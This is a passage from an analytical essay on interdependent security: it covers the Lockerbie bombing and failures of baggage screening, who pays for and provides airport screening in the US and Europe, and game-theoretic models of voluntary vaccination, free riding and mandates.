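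With certain costs, individuals protected 78 per cent of the time and groups only 32 per cent, but with random losses groups protected more often than individuals, 52 per cent to 22 per cent. Recordings of the discussions suggest this was partly because, when costs were certain, half the groups had a member who realised that not protecting was always cheaper and who could easily persuade the others. When losses were random, only 17 per cent of the groups had such a member, and some groups preferred the safer option and rejected proposals to go unprotected. In a follow-up, *Why do groups cooperate more than individuals to reduce risks?*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther (2013) found that group members were more concerned about risk because they wanted to avoid guilt and blame.

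A committee may therefore be less likely than an individual to ignore an uncertain danger. This caution helps when a network has too little protection, but it could be wasteful when protection mainly diverts attacks. Each group also controlled only its own side and faced another group that could free ride, so it was not a single defender.

None of these experiments directly compares a single defender of a whole network with separate owners of the same network. Shafran's game would suit such a test, with one participant choosing for all seven players and receiving their combined earnings. A second version could hide the full payoff table from that participant, to test whether a human defender who has to learn the risks from experience still does better than separate owners.

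## Airline security

A bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, on 21 December 1988, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The attack is the standard example of interdependent security because the bomb was in a suitcase transferred from another airline. The official account of how the suitcase got through differs from economists' usual account and shows that a central rule achieves little without enforcement.

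### The route of the suitcase

A Scottish court tried two Libyan men for the bombing and convicted one of them in 2001. According to the High Court of Justiciary's *Opinion of the Court*, the suitcase left Luqa airport in Malta on an Air Malta flight, although no passenger on that flight had checked it in. It was moved at Frankfurt to a Pan Am feeder flight to London, and at Heathrow to flight 103 for New York. The High Court rejected a final appeal after the man's death, according to Scottish Legal News' *High Court rejects final posthumous appeal against Lockerbie bomber’s conviction*.

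Three airports could have stopped the suitcase.

| Airport | Usual checks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Luqa | Soldiers tested bags for explosives, and loaders counted them | Unknown; the test would not normally detect Semtex, and the count showed no extra bag |
| Frankfurt | Pan Am X-rayed bags from other airlines | The X-ray operator missed the bomb, and nobody checked whether the bag's owner was on board |
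| Heathrow | Pan Am X-rayed bags from other airlines | This bag came from a Pan Am flight, so it went straight from one plane to the other |

Kunreuther and Heal (2004) write that the airline in Malta had "minimal security procedures" and that neither Frankfurt nor London inspected the bag because each assumed that the airport of origin had done so. *Interdependent Security in Interconnected Networks* (Heal, Kearns and colleagues, 2009) repeats this account. The court, however, called security at Luqa, the Maltese airport, "relatively elaborate" and considered it a major difficulty for the prosecution that there was no explanation of how the bag got on board there.

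Both articles also describe the bomb as designed to explode above 28,000 feet, but the court found that a timer alone set it off. The plane had been cruising at 31,000 feet for about seven minutes when it went off, according to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

Pan Am was X-raying transferred bags in 1988, so Kunreuther and Heal can't be right that El Al was until recently the only airline that checked them. The two airlines differed in how much they could rely on their own checks. In Kunreuther and Heal's account, El Al's screening protected it completely from other airlines' carelessness. Pan Am's X-rays could not reliably detect plastic explosive, so the airline still depended on security at Malta to keep bombs out. Its staff at Heathrow in turn depended on the check at Frankfurt.

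Air Malta carried the bomb to Frankfurt and lost nothing. This is an extreme case of the spillover in the baggage model. If the attackers only want to destroy American planes, an airline from another country has no reason of its own to look for their bombs.

### A rule that nobody enforced

A US rule already covered this suitcase. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated airline security, required American airlines at Frankfurt and Heathrow to match every checked bag with a passenger on board. They could carry an unmatched bag only if they had opened and searched it.

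Matching transferred bags to passengers was slow, because Pan Am often had no record of the passengers until they reached the gate. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990) found that by April 1988 Pan Am had stopped matching these bags and relied on X-rays instead. Pan Am's head of security for Europe had asked headquarters whether this was acceptable. Headquarters replied that if a transferring passenger failed to appear and the bag was already loaded, "we go!!!!!" Pan Am said an FAA official had approved the change verbally, but the official denied it.

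Cost was part of the problem. Pan Am's security chief for West Germany reported in October 1988 that he had been told to keep staff to a minimum "for financial reasons". The man who X-rayed the transferred bags on 21 December had been in the job for seven weeks. He had trained for half a day with a colleague and a few hours with a supervisor.

FAA inspectors visited Pan Am twice at Frankfurt and once at Heathrow between April and December 1988, but cited it for no violations. One of them wrote that only hard work and "the tenuous threads of luck" held the Frankfurt operation together, yet concluded that it met the minimum requirements. In May 1989, five months after the bombing, an inspector rated the other four American airlines at Frankfurt "good" and Pan Am "totally unsatisfactory". All five were subject to the same rule. Pan Am corrected the violations that September, within a week of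 when its chief executive met the head of the FAA.

The commission did not claim that matching bags to passengers would certainly have prevented the bombing, because investigators had not yet established how the bomb got on board. The court later found that the bomb was in an unaccompanied bag. This makes it much more likely that matching would have prevented the bombing, since the rule was meant to catch such bags.

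Passengers could not have enforced the rule by choosing a safer airline. In 1986 Pan Am advertised its new security programme as one of the most far-reaching in the industry. A few months later, its consultants reported that only "good fortune" had prevented an act of terrorism. They told the commission that senior management would not let them present the report to the board.

Legal liability was also weak. The Warsaw Convention, an international treaty, capped an airline's liability at $75,000 per passenger unless it was guilty of wilful misconduct, or about $18 million for the 243 passengers on flight 103. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Air Disaster at Lockerbie Scotland on Dec. 21, 1988, In re* describes the 1992 trial in which a jury found Pan Am guilty of wilful misconduct that was a substantial cause of the disaster. The jury awarded the families of three passengers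 almost $20 million. A merely careless airline would have owed less than that for all 243 passengers, so it had much less reason to prevent a bombing than the size of the loss would suggest.

### From national rules to international ones

American rules on baggage did not bind foreign airlines. The commission found that other governments had not set equally strict rules for their own airlines, and that the United States had relied on weak international standards. Pan Am tried to show at its trial that X-raying transferred bags complied with British regulations, but the judge excluded the evidence.

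American airlines also had to negotiate with foreign governments for permission to carry out the checks that the FAA required. The commission wanted the State Department to take over these negotiations, and the proposal appears in a later list of follow-up actions, *Recommendations of the President’s Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism*. The U.S. Congress's *Aviation Security Improvement Act* (1990) has a section on a proposal to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets minimum standards for its member states. The agency cannot inspect every bag or punish an airline, so each country must enforce the standards itself.

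The European Union has gone further, with common rules that bind its members. They allow "one-stop security", under which passengers and bags screened at one covered airport need not be screened again when they change planes at another. This saves time and money, but by design it creates the reliance that Kunreuther and Heal describe, because the security of a hub that accepts bags without checking them is limited by the weakest screening among the airports that send them.

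Central rules can also impose the same mistake on every airline. After the Lockerbie bombing, the FAA planned to make American airlines buy 150 machines for detecting plastic explosive, at a cost of about $175 million. In normal use, the machines could reliably detect only at least twice the amount in the flight 103 bomb. The commission recommended postponing the purchase until better equipment was available.

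### Who decides, who pays and who screens

Before the attacks of September 2001, US airlines were responsible for screening and usually hired contractors to do it, under FAA rules. Congress responded to the attacks with the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which moved responsibility to a new federal agency, the TSA. Federal employees took over screening at all but five commercial airports, where contractors remained as part of a trial. The change therefore centralised payment for screening and the work itself, as well as decisions about it.

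In *Who Should Pay for Interdependent Risk?*, Kuper, Massacci and colleagues divide European countries into two groups, largely on the basis of a 2004 survey. In Germany, Italy and Finland, the state paid for airport security from taxes. In Britain, France, Denmark and Belgium, each airport was responsible for its own security, under the supervision of a national authority, and charged passengers for it.

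| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who pays | Who provides screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States before 2001 | FAA | Airlines | Contractors hired by airlines |
| United States now, most airports | TSA | Passengers and the federal government | Federal employees |
| United States now, partnership airports | TSA | Passengers and the federal government | Contractors hired by TSA |
| Germany and Italy in 2004 | European Union and national government | Passengers, through state taxes | The state |
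| Britain and Denmark in 2004 | European Union and national government | Passengers, through airport charges | The airport |

Passengers paid a flat charge of roughly €5 to €7 each under both European systems. The charge rarely covered the full cost, and in 12 of the 13 countries with a deficit the airports paid most of the difference.

A flat charge per passenger is hardest on small airports. Kuper and colleagues use Munich, with 37.7 million passengers a year, as an example of a large airport and Ancona in Italy, with half a million, as a small one. If meeting a common standard cost each airport €3 million a year plus €5 per passenger, a charge of €6 per passenger would leave Munich with a surplus of about €35 million and Ancona €2.5 million short. If each airport kept the money it collected, Ancona would have to raise its charge to €11 or fail to meet the standard. A central fund could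 cover Ancona's shortfall with a small part of Munich's surplus.

Kuper and colleagues model airports and attackers, and find that mandatory spending levels minimise the total expected cost to society but divide it unfairly between different kinds of airport. The association of European airports wants governments to pay, arguing that terrorists usually attack a country and not a particular airport. The association has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its argument has merit, because much of the benefit from preventing an attack goes to people who never use the airport.

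None of this shows which system is safer. Successful attacks are so rare that a country could have poor security for decades without suffering one, and terrorists want to attack some countries more than others.

### Federal screeners and contractors

The American arrangement allows a comparison between government employees and contractors. Since 2004, airports have been able to apply to use private screeners under the TSA's Screening Partnership Program. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme in 2012, when 16 airports were taking part. Contractors had to follow the same procedures as federal screeners, meet the same standards for hiring and training, and offer at least the same pay and benefits.

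GAO compared the two workforces on four measures, using data for fiscal years 2009 to 2011. It also interviewed managers and screeners at five pairs of airports. Each pair had one airport with private screeners and one with federal screeners, similar in passenger numbers, baggage, staffing and checkpoints. The public version of the audit omits the detailed results for security reasons.

Defense Daily reported some of the results, in which private screeners did better than the national averages on some measures and worse on others. One test projects images of dangerous objects onto the X-ray screen to see whether the screener notices them. Airports with private screeners beat the average for airports of their type in about half of the comparisons. That is roughly what one would expect if the two workforces were equally good, although the comparison could easily miss a small difference.

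The airports had applied for private screeners, so they were not a random sample and might have differed from other airports in ways that also affected the results. Airport managers most often cited better customer service and more flexible staffing as advantages of the programme.

TSA paid a consulting firm $442,521 in 2007 to compare cost and performance at airports with private and federal screeners, according to a 2009 review by GAO. The review concluded that the study was too weak to base decisions on, and GAO asked for statistical tests of the differences in performance, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The study also left out some costs of federal screening, which made contractors look relatively expensive. After correcting for most of this, TSA estimated that airports with private screeners would cost 3 per cent more to run in 2011. In 2014, GAO reported that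 TSA had improved both its monitoring of screeners and its cost comparisons.

These audits provide little evidence about decentralised defence because the contractors had so little discretion. The original trial at five airports was supposed to test whether more local flexibility would improve screening, but the full title of GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) states that contractors had "little flexibility" to try new approaches. Changing the employer while keeping the rules, budget and pay the same tests only whether the employer matters, and so far there is no good evidence that it does.

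### The attempt to privatise more screening

Relying on one federal agency also carries a risk. During the government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025, federal screeners had to work without pay, so a dispute in Congress unrelated to aviation put pressure on staffing at nearly every large airport at once. Using private screeners offers some protection, because a contractor may be able to keep paying its staff, but this protection is limited because TSA funds their work too.

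In 2026 the Trump administration's budget proposal for 2027 called for handing more airport security to private companies, according to Skores and Luhby (2026) in *TSA security to be privatized at Tampa International Airport*. A new programme, Gold+, was to let contractors take over screening and other security work. The first three airports joined in July, according to CBS News' *Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines airports join new TSA privatized security initiative*.

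The nominee to run the TSA told senators that private screening did not threaten the future of the agency's workforce (Yamat, 2026, *Trump's pick to lead TSA calls private airport screening program 'pro-worker'*). Critics saw the Gold+ plan as a return to the arrangements before 2001 (Wimbish, 2026, *TSA Privatization Returns Airport Security to a Dangerous Past*). The comparison is only partly fair. Before 2001, airlines chose and paid the contractors, so they could save money by accepting worse screening. Under Gold+, the federal government would still have been responsible for the result, though it would have had to supervise more companies.

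By late August, TSA had dropped Gold+ and said it would "evolve" the existing partnership programme instead, according to Vasile (2026) in *TSA Scraps ‘Gold+’*. The federal government therefore still sets the rules at every commercial airport, and private screening remains an option under those rules.

### An attacker who looks for the weakest airport

The baggage model explains why airlines might neglect a danger that mostly threatens others, and why a common rule could leave them all better off. But it treats the chance of a bomb in an unscreened bag as fixed, even though terrorists can choose where to check in a bomb.

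Suppose ten airports send bags to the same hub. Nine detect 90 per cent of bombs, and the tenth detects only 20 per cent. The table shows the chance that a bomb gets through to the hub.

| Policy | Bomb starts at a random airport | Attacker chooses the weakest airport |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 17% | 80% |
| Raise the nine better airports to 99% | 9% | 80% |
| Raise the weakest airport to 90% | 10% | 10% |

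If the starting point is random, the two improvements are almost equally good. Against an attacker who knows the airports, the first is useless. This is the main argument for an international minimum standard, and also for helping poor countries to meet it. After terrorists loaded bombs onto cargo flights in Yemen in 2010, Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *In a networked world, no longer controlling our own destinies*, recommended that rich countries give money for this purpose. (They also name the airport in the Lockerbie case as Gozo, when it was Luqa.)

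Such aid could easily pay for itself. If the hub in the example faces one attempted bombing every thousand years, and a successful one costs $1 billion, bringing the weakest airport up to standard is worth $700,000 a year to the hub. But if that airport sends bags to several other hubs, each hub would prefer that another pay. A common fund would solve this free-rider problem.

Attackers can also change their methods. The Lockerbie bomb was inside a radio cassette player, and weeks earlier the German authority responsible for Frankfurt airport had warned American airlines there that a similar device would be very difficult to see on an X-ray. Matching bags with passengers stops a bomber who stays on the ground, but not one who is willing to die. The hijackers of September 2001 boarded as ordinary passengers, and the bombs from Yemen travelled as freight. A rule that is right for one kind of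 attack may therefore move the danger elsewhere, and an authority that regulates only checked luggage will not notice the change.

Terrorists who want to destroy an American plane will not attack a Maltese one instead, so better screening by an American airline may change only the airport where they check in the bag. The airline remains the target, and its protection depends on airports that it does not control. But better screening could also divert an attack to another American airline. An attacker in Frankfurt in 1989 would have had good reason to prefer Pan Am to its four better-protected competitors, and if Pan Am had improved its security, the others might have wanted to stay ahead.

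### What needs a common authority

Transfers are the strongest reason for common rules in aviation. An airline can protect itself by checking every transferred bag, as El Al did, but at a busy hub this means repeating work that the first airport could have done more easily. An expert quoted by Kunreuther and Heal says that a passenger check can take hours, and that British Airways preferred to cancel a flight in such cases. If the first airport does the screening, the others need more than a competitor's promise that it was done properly.

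The case for regulation is stronger because the losses are large and rare. An airline may never have a bomb on board and so never discover that its screening is poor. A regulator can find weaknesses before a disaster by testing many airports, though this helps only if it acts on the results. Airlines and airports are also far easier to inspect than millions of computer owners, because there are relatively few of them and they already need licences to operate.

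The common authority should set the minimum standard, test whether airports meet it, and make sure small or poor ones can afford it. It is also best placed to decide where to send scarce extra protection, such as random-check teams, because an attacker can exploit gaps between separate plans.

Other decisions can stay local. An airport knows better than a national agency when its queues are longest, how many lanes it needs and how to arrange them. It can also choose between public employees and a contractor, since the American audits found no clear difference between them. But the choice should not rest with someone who profits from weaker screening and bears little of the loss, as airlines did before 2001. An airport or airline that wants to replace a required check with a cheaper one, as Pan Am did at Frankfurt, should need written permission from an authority responsible for the whole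 network.

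## Vaccination

Like baggage screening, vaccination protects other people. But vaccination choices are usually strategic substitutes, because a vaccine is worth less to a person when others have had it and there are fewer people to catch the disease from.

Kunreuther and Heal point out that if everyone else has had a perfect vaccine and the disease can come only from another person, the last person has no reason to accept the cost and side effects. Full voluntary coverage is therefore not an equilibrium. If the vaccine is cheap and the disease common, zero coverage isn't one either, so some people vaccinate and others do not, even if they are all alike. Identical airlines, by contrast, all make the same choice. An outside source of infection changes the incentives for vaccination. For example, people catch tetanus mainly from soil, so a neighbour's vaccination does not reduce one's own reason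 to vaccinate.

### A model of a childhood disease

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, ask how far voluntary coverage falls short when a disease is always present. In their model, parents decide whether to vaccinate each child at birth. The vaccine protects completely and for life, and everyone mixes with everyone else. R is the number of people one case would infect if everyone were susceptible. Vaccination, including its side effects, is r times as bad as catching the disease, where r is less than 1. The share of children who get the vaccine is p.

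The appendix to *Vaccination dilemma on an evolving social network* (2019) derives an unvaccinated person's risk from equations for births, infections and deaths, but counting people gives the same answer. While the disease stays at a steady level, each case infects exactly one other person. It would infect R people if all were susceptible, so one person in R must be susceptible at any time. In the model, death from other causes is equally likely for everyone, so a share 1/R of people die without having had either the disease or the vaccine. They all come from the share 1−p who went unvaccinated. The chance that an unvaccinated person escapes infection for life is therefore 1/(R(1−p)), and the chance of catching the disease is

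1 − 1/(R(1−p))

If R = 10 and 50 of every 100 children are vaccinated, 40 of the other 50 catch the disease, so an unvaccinated child's risk is 80 per cent. The risk falls to zero and the disease dies out when coverage reaches 1 − 1/R, or 90 per cent.

Parents who care only about their own child vaccinate if the risk is greater than r. Coverage therefore settles where the two are equal:

p = 1 − 1/(R(1−r))

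This is always below 1 − 1/R unless vaccination costs nothing. If r is above 1 − 1/R, nobody vaccinates, because the disease is not worth avoiding at that price even when it is most common. (*Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016), a long review of such models, prints the condition for positive coverage as (1−r)R < 1, when it should be greater than 1.)

The table works out two cases, with the cost of one infection set at 1.

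| | R = 10, r = 0.1 | R = 2, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary coverage | 88.9% | 16.7% |
| Coverage needed for elimination | 90% | 50% |
| Share who catch the disease under voluntary choice | 1.1% | 33.3% |
| Average cost under voluntary choice | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average cost at elimination | 0.09 | 0.20 |

A general formula for the loss follows from the model. In equilibrium, parents are indifferent between vaccinating at a cost of r and running a risk of r, so the average cost is r. A single defender would vaccinate just enough children to eliminate the disease, because up to that point each vaccination prevents exactly one infection, which costs more than the vaccination. The average cost is then r(1 − 1/R). Dividing one by the other gives a price of anarchy of

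R/(R−1)

The ratio doesn't depend on r, provided some parents vaccinate. It is 2 when R is 2, but only 1.07 when R is 15, a typical value for measles. Voluntary choice is therefore relatively most wasteful for diseases that spread slowly. With a very infectious disease, staying unvaccinated is so dangerous that most parents vaccinate out of self-interest.

### Small risks and vaccine scares

If the disease is much worse than the vaccine, voluntary coverage comes very close to the herd immunity threshold. Brettin, Rossi–Goldthorpe and colleagues (2018), in *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination*, find that self-interested vaccination against Ebola would fall negligibly short of this threshold. They conclude that eradication is feasible if public education accompanies a voluntary programme.

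However, a small gap in coverage can leave a lot of disease. In Bauch and Earn's model with R = 2 and r = 0.01, voluntary coverage is 49.5 per cent, half a percentage point below the threshold. About one person in 200 still catches the disease at some time, which would be a disaster if the disease were Ebola. To close the gap, education would have to persuade some people to vaccinate for the sake of others.

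The same formula suggests that well-informed free riding is a poor explanation of low measles vaccination coverage. If R is 15 and vaccination is a hundredth as bad as the disease, self-interested parents vaccinate 93.27 per cent of children, just short of the 93.33 per cent needed for elimination. Yet in England, coverage with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine fell to about 80 per cent in 2003–04, after a scare based on a false link with autism. The model gives that figure only if parents think the vaccine is two-thirds as bad as measles. Fear of the vaccine, or difficulty in getting it, must explain most of the shortfall.

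The two causes can reinforce each other, since a parent worried about the vaccine has less reason to overcome that worry when the disease is rare. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* suggests that this kind of self-interested behaviour may have contributed both to the MMR decline and to the fall in whooping cough vaccination in England and Wales in the 1970s.

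Bauch and Earn conclude that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to reduce coverage more for diseases that spread more easily. Their formula supports this for severe scares but not for moderate ones. Suppose that r starts at 0.1, so that coverage is 88.9 per cent when R is 10 and 44.4 per cent when R is 2. If a scare raises r to 0.5, coverage falls to 80 per cent when R is 10 and to zero when R is 2. The drop is larger for the more infectious disease only if r rises above about 0.82.

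They also find that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even if perceived risk falls a long way. When R is 10 and r has returned to 0.1, the net benefit of vaccinating is 0.8 if nobody else vaccinates, 0.4 at 80 per cent coverage and less than 0.07 at 88 per cent. Parents therefore have less reason to return to vaccination as coverage recovers. MMR coverage in England took nearly a decade to return to its level before the scare.

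An outbreak can lead parents to resume vaccinating sooner. California had more than 16,000 measles cases and 75 deaths between 1988 and 1990. According to *Risk of disease and willingness to vaccinate in the United States* (2020), vaccination rose most where media coverage was heaviest, and the response faded with time and distance. Relying on outbreaks to maintain vaccination rates harms people and keeps the disease in circulation.

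Parents may also copy people they know instead of calculating risks. *Vaccination dilemma on an evolving social network* models people who compare themselves with one contact and tend to copy whoever did better. Vaccinated people copy unvaccinated contacts who stayed healthy, while unvaccinated people who fell ill copy the vaccinated. If people react strongly to any difference, coverage settles at 1 − 2/R whatever the vaccine costs, which is 80 per cent when R is 10. At that level, an unvaccinated person has an even chance of infection. Coverage rises towards the elimination threshold if vaccinated people keep in touch longer with those who fell ill than with those who avoided infection. *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage* (2018) also finds that copying can bring coverage close to the social optimum, while self-interested calculation falls short.

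### Vaccines that protect only partly

People usually gain less from vaccination when more of those around them are vaccinated. Heal and Kunreuther's *The Vaccination Game* (2005) shows that an imperfect vaccine can reverse this effect. Vaccination may then change from a strategic substitute into a strategic complement, as in airline security, and tipping becomes possible.

For example, if a vaccine cuts a person's rate of infection by 85 per cent but the disease is everywhere, most vaccinated people will still catch it eventually. As other people get vaccinated and the disease becomes rarer, rows further down this table apply.

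| Lifetime risk without the vaccine | Lifetime risk with it | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| 91% | 60% | 31 points |
| 72% | 28% | 44 points |
| 50% | 13% | 37 points |
| 17% | 3% | 14 points |

In the first three rows, vaccination by others makes one's own more worthwhile, but after that the usual free riding returns. Complementarity therefore helps to start a vaccination programme but does not lead to elimination of the disease. *Social vs. individual age-dependent costs of imperfect vaccination* (2023) extends the finding that voluntary vaccination cannot eradicate a disease to imperfect vaccines and age-dependent costs.

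*Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak* (Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues, 2022) applies a model of this type to mpox, formerly called monkeypox, with R at about 2.1 and a vaccine that is 85 per cent effective. In the model, nobody vaccinates if catching mpox costs less than about 2.6 times as much as vaccination. When nobody else is vaccinated, a person's lifetime risk of infection is 53 per cent without the vaccine and 14 per cent with it. The vaccine therefore lowers the risk by 38 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if an infection costs at least 1/0.38, or 2.6, times as much as vaccination.

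Augsburger and colleagues recommend compulsory vaccination for people at risk, but their model only weakly supports this. They had no reliable data on costs and assumed a ratio of 2.5, just below the point at which people start to vaccinate. If the ratio is 10, voluntary vaccination cuts annual cases from almost 60 to about 10 per 10,000 people, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that voluntary vaccination would not reduce cases substantially.

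They also argue that a minimum vaccination rate is necessary when mpox spreads faster, because two outcomes can then be stable, one of them with no vaccination. With R at 4.2, however, their equations give two stable outcomes only if the cost ratio is between about 2.26 and 2.29.

The model also assumes that mpox has become endemic and that everyone mixes evenly, but the 2022 outbreak mostly affected men who have sex with men. In the United States, cases fell sharply from August 2022 without a general mandate, as people at risk sought vaccines and changed their behaviour and some became immune through infection.

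### The first years of a new vaccine

Free riders rely on other people's immunity, so free riding should not appear when a vaccine is new. Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball (2010), in *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs*, ask how long it takes to emerge. They use a model based on measles, in which the vaccine is free and each year's parents know what risks their child will face. The eight scenarios vary disease severity (high or low), vaccine effectiveness (95 or 70 per cent), and whether occasional cases arrive from outside.

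Parents of the first eligible children vaccinate almost all of them because the disease is still common. In every scenario, free riding appears within two to five years. Coverage then drops but stays fairly high if the disease is severe, while for a mild disease it can swing widely, and in some years nobody vaccinates. Parents who refuse make an outbreak more likely, which gives parents a year or two later a stronger reason to vaccinate. When the disease is severe, cases from outside make coverage steadier because they keep the risk from disappearing.

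The timing depends on how dangerous parents think the vaccine is, and Bauch and colleagues chose the range of perceived risks to show the possible patterns, not to match real vaccines. Real parents also cannot foresee epidemics as precisely as parents in the model do. A more practical finding is that parents in the first years of a programme will accept a vaccine risk that later parents refuse. A safety trial only large enough to reassure the first group may therefore be too small to sustain the programme.

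### Protecting the vulnerable or stopping the spread

People differ in how much danger they face and how much they pose to others. Suppose a child has a 60 per cent chance of catching flu, which would cost the child $50 and cause $400 of harm to others. An older person has a 20 per cent chance, but the illness would cost them $1,000 and cause $50 of harm to others. Getting vaccinated costs $100 in time and trouble.

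The vaccine is worth $200 to the older person, who seeks it, but only $30 to the child, whose parents don't seek it. A planner with one dose would give it to the child, because this prevents $270 of harm in total, compared with $210 for the older person. This choice assumes that the vaccine stops transmission. If it prevented only illness, vaccinating the child would prevent only $30 of harm, and the older person should get the dose.

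A randomised trial in Hutterite farming colonies in western Canada measured this kind of spillover in 2008–09. Children received a flu vaccine in some colonies and a hepatitis A vaccine, for comparison, in others. Among people who did not take part in the vaccination, 3.1 per cent caught flu in the flu-vaccine colonies and 7.6 per cent in the comparison colonies. The colonies are small and close-knit, so the effect may be weaker in a city.

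*Optimal H1N1 vaccination strategies based on self-interest versus group interest* (Shim, Meyers and Galvani, 2011) compares individuals' vaccination choices with a planner's for the 2009 flu pandemic in the United States. The model has five age groups and uses survey data on who meets whom. Without a vaccine, 57 per cent of people aged 5 to 24 would catch the virus, but only 14 per cent of those aged 65 or over, many of whom had some immunity from earlier strains. Adults aged 25 to 49 would account for about half of the deaths. The vaccine is free, but getting it costs $20 in time and travel.

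If the vaccine arrives three weeks before the pandemic peaks, self-interested vaccination reaches 76 per cent coverage, compared with the planner's optimum of 82 per cent. If it arrives three weeks after the peak, the figures are 37 and 73 per cent, and the difference between age groups is much larger.

| Age | Coverage from self-interest, after the peak | Planner's coverage, after the peak |
|---|---|---|
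| 0–4 | 0% | 43% |
| 5–24 | 23% | 83% |
| 25–49 | 88% | 88% |
| 50–64 | 0% | 90% |

Adults aged 25 to 49 want the vaccine even when it arrives late, because their own risk of serious illness is high. Many younger people have already had the virus by then, and the rest face less danger. The planner still vaccinates most of them because they spread the virus to others.

When the vaccine is early, however, the planner does very little better than self-interested individuals. Its plan prevents 182 hospital admissions per 100,000 people, compared with 179 under self-interest, and both prevent nine deaths. In this model, the vaccine's timing matters far more than who decides how to use it. If it arrives three weeks later, at the peak, even the planner prevents only 112 admissions and six deaths.

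### Mandates, payments and persuasion

In Bauch and Earn's model, requiring every child to be vaccinated prevents free riding but leaves the average loss at r, the same as when parents choose freely. The single defender does better only by stopping at the elimination threshold and sparing the remaining children the vaccine. A mandate with exemptions can therefore do better than a universal one, as long as the exemptions do not exceed 1/R of the population, or 10 per cent when R is 10.

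A mandate for only some people may also fail to raise total coverage. If R is 10, r is 0.1 and a law requires half of all families to vaccinate, the others can rely on them and cut their own coverage to 77.8 per cent. Total coverage remains 88.9 per cent. In airline security, by contrast, requiring a few airlines to screen can lead the rest to screen too.

The stronger case for mandates comes from what this model leaves out. Some parents misjudge the vaccine. If R is 10, the vaccine's true cost is 0.01 and parents think it is 0.5, then coverage is 80 per cent, one person in ten catches the disease, and the average true cost is about 0.11. A universal mandate would reduce that average to 0.01. There are also people, such as young babies and those with weak immune systems, who cannot have certain vaccines and depend entirely on the people around them being vaccinated.

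A disease can also persist in places with low coverage even when average coverage is above the threshold. Suppose that R is 10, that 95 per cent of people live in places with 93 per cent coverage, and that the rest live in places with 50 per cent coverage. Average coverage is about 91 per cent, which is above the threshold. But if people in the low-coverage places mix only with one another, the disease persists there, and an unvaccinated person there has an 80 per cent chance of catching it.

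Evidence from places that tightened their rules favours mandates but is not conclusive. California stopped allowing exemptions for personal belief in 2016. The share of children starting kindergarten with all required vaccines rose from 90.4 per cent in 2014–15 to 95.6 per cent in 2016–17. Nearly half of the rise came before the law took effect, after a measles outbreak at Disneyland and stricter checks by schools. Medical exemptions also increased, which suggests that some parents used them in place of personal-belief exemptions.

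Payments work best where the obstacles are practical. In a randomised trial in rural Rajasthan, India, 6 per cent of young children had all their basic vaccines in villages that received no special help. Regular, reliable vaccination camps raised this to 18 per cent, or to 39 per cent when the camps also gave families lentils and metal plates. In a Swedish trial in 2021, an offer of about $24 raised uptake of the COVID-19 vaccine from about 72 to 76 per cent.

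In Bauch and Earn's model, making the injection free is not enough by itself to eliminate the disease, because the subsidy must also compensate people fully for their time and the risk of side effects. With R = 2 and r = 0.4, a subsidy of 0.3 raises coverage from 16.7 to 44.4 per cent, but elimination requires 50 per cent.

Ntais and Talias (2026), in *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, warn that payments are less suitable when the problem is mistrust, because people may take a payment as a sign that the vaccine is unusually dangerous. They also object to calling people free riders when they cannot get to a clinic.

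Persuasion can be enough in some countries. Sweden kept measles coverage at about 97 per cent through the 2010s without a mandate. *Statistical physics of vaccination* describes a model in which parents learn from public health authorities as well as from one another. In this model, enough public effort can lift voluntary coverage above the elimination threshold. The model fits an earlier rise in Italian measles vaccination better than one in which parents only copy one another. But Italian coverage later fell, and in 2017 the government made measles vaccination compulsory for children. Coverage rose from 87 per cent in 2016 to about 94 per cent in 2019.

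The most serious objection to compulsion is that it imposes a medical risk on a healthy person for the benefit of others, whereas a screening rule costs an airline only money. Just below the elimination threshold, the person who must vaccinate gains almost nothing, because the infection prevented is almost certainly someone else's. A defender of mandates can reply that this infection is the harm caused by refusing, and that it falls partly on babies, who have no choice. This reply is strong for measles, where the vaccine blocks transmission and serious side effects are very rare, but much weaker for a vaccine that mainly protects the recipient.

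The authority may also be wrong about the danger. In 1976, the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, in roughly one recipient in 100,000. The programme was voluntary, but a mandate would have required people who doubted the government's forecast to take the same risk.

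Ntais and Talias consider mandates most defensible when refusal does serious harm to others, the vaccine is easy to get, and people with legitimate reasons can be exempt. Otherwise, they argue, penalties can harden resistance and fall most heavily on disadvantaged people. Mandates also vary in how coercive they are. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination in a case over a $5 fine, which a determined objector could pay and remain unvaccinated. Barring an unvaccinated child from school is a far heavier penalty for most families.

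American policy has recently moved away from compulsion while measles has returned. MMR coverage among children starting kindergarten fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25. The United States had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years. An outbreak that began in a poorly vaccinated community in West Texas caused 762 cases in the state and killed two children. In September 2025, Florida's surgeon general announced a plan to end all school vaccine requirements, although removing the measles requirement needed a change in the law. In January 2026, the federal government shortened the list of vaccines it recommends for every child but kept the measles vaccine on it. Canada, where childhood vaccination is mostly a matter for the provinces, lost its measles elimination status in November 2025.

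### Countries as nodes

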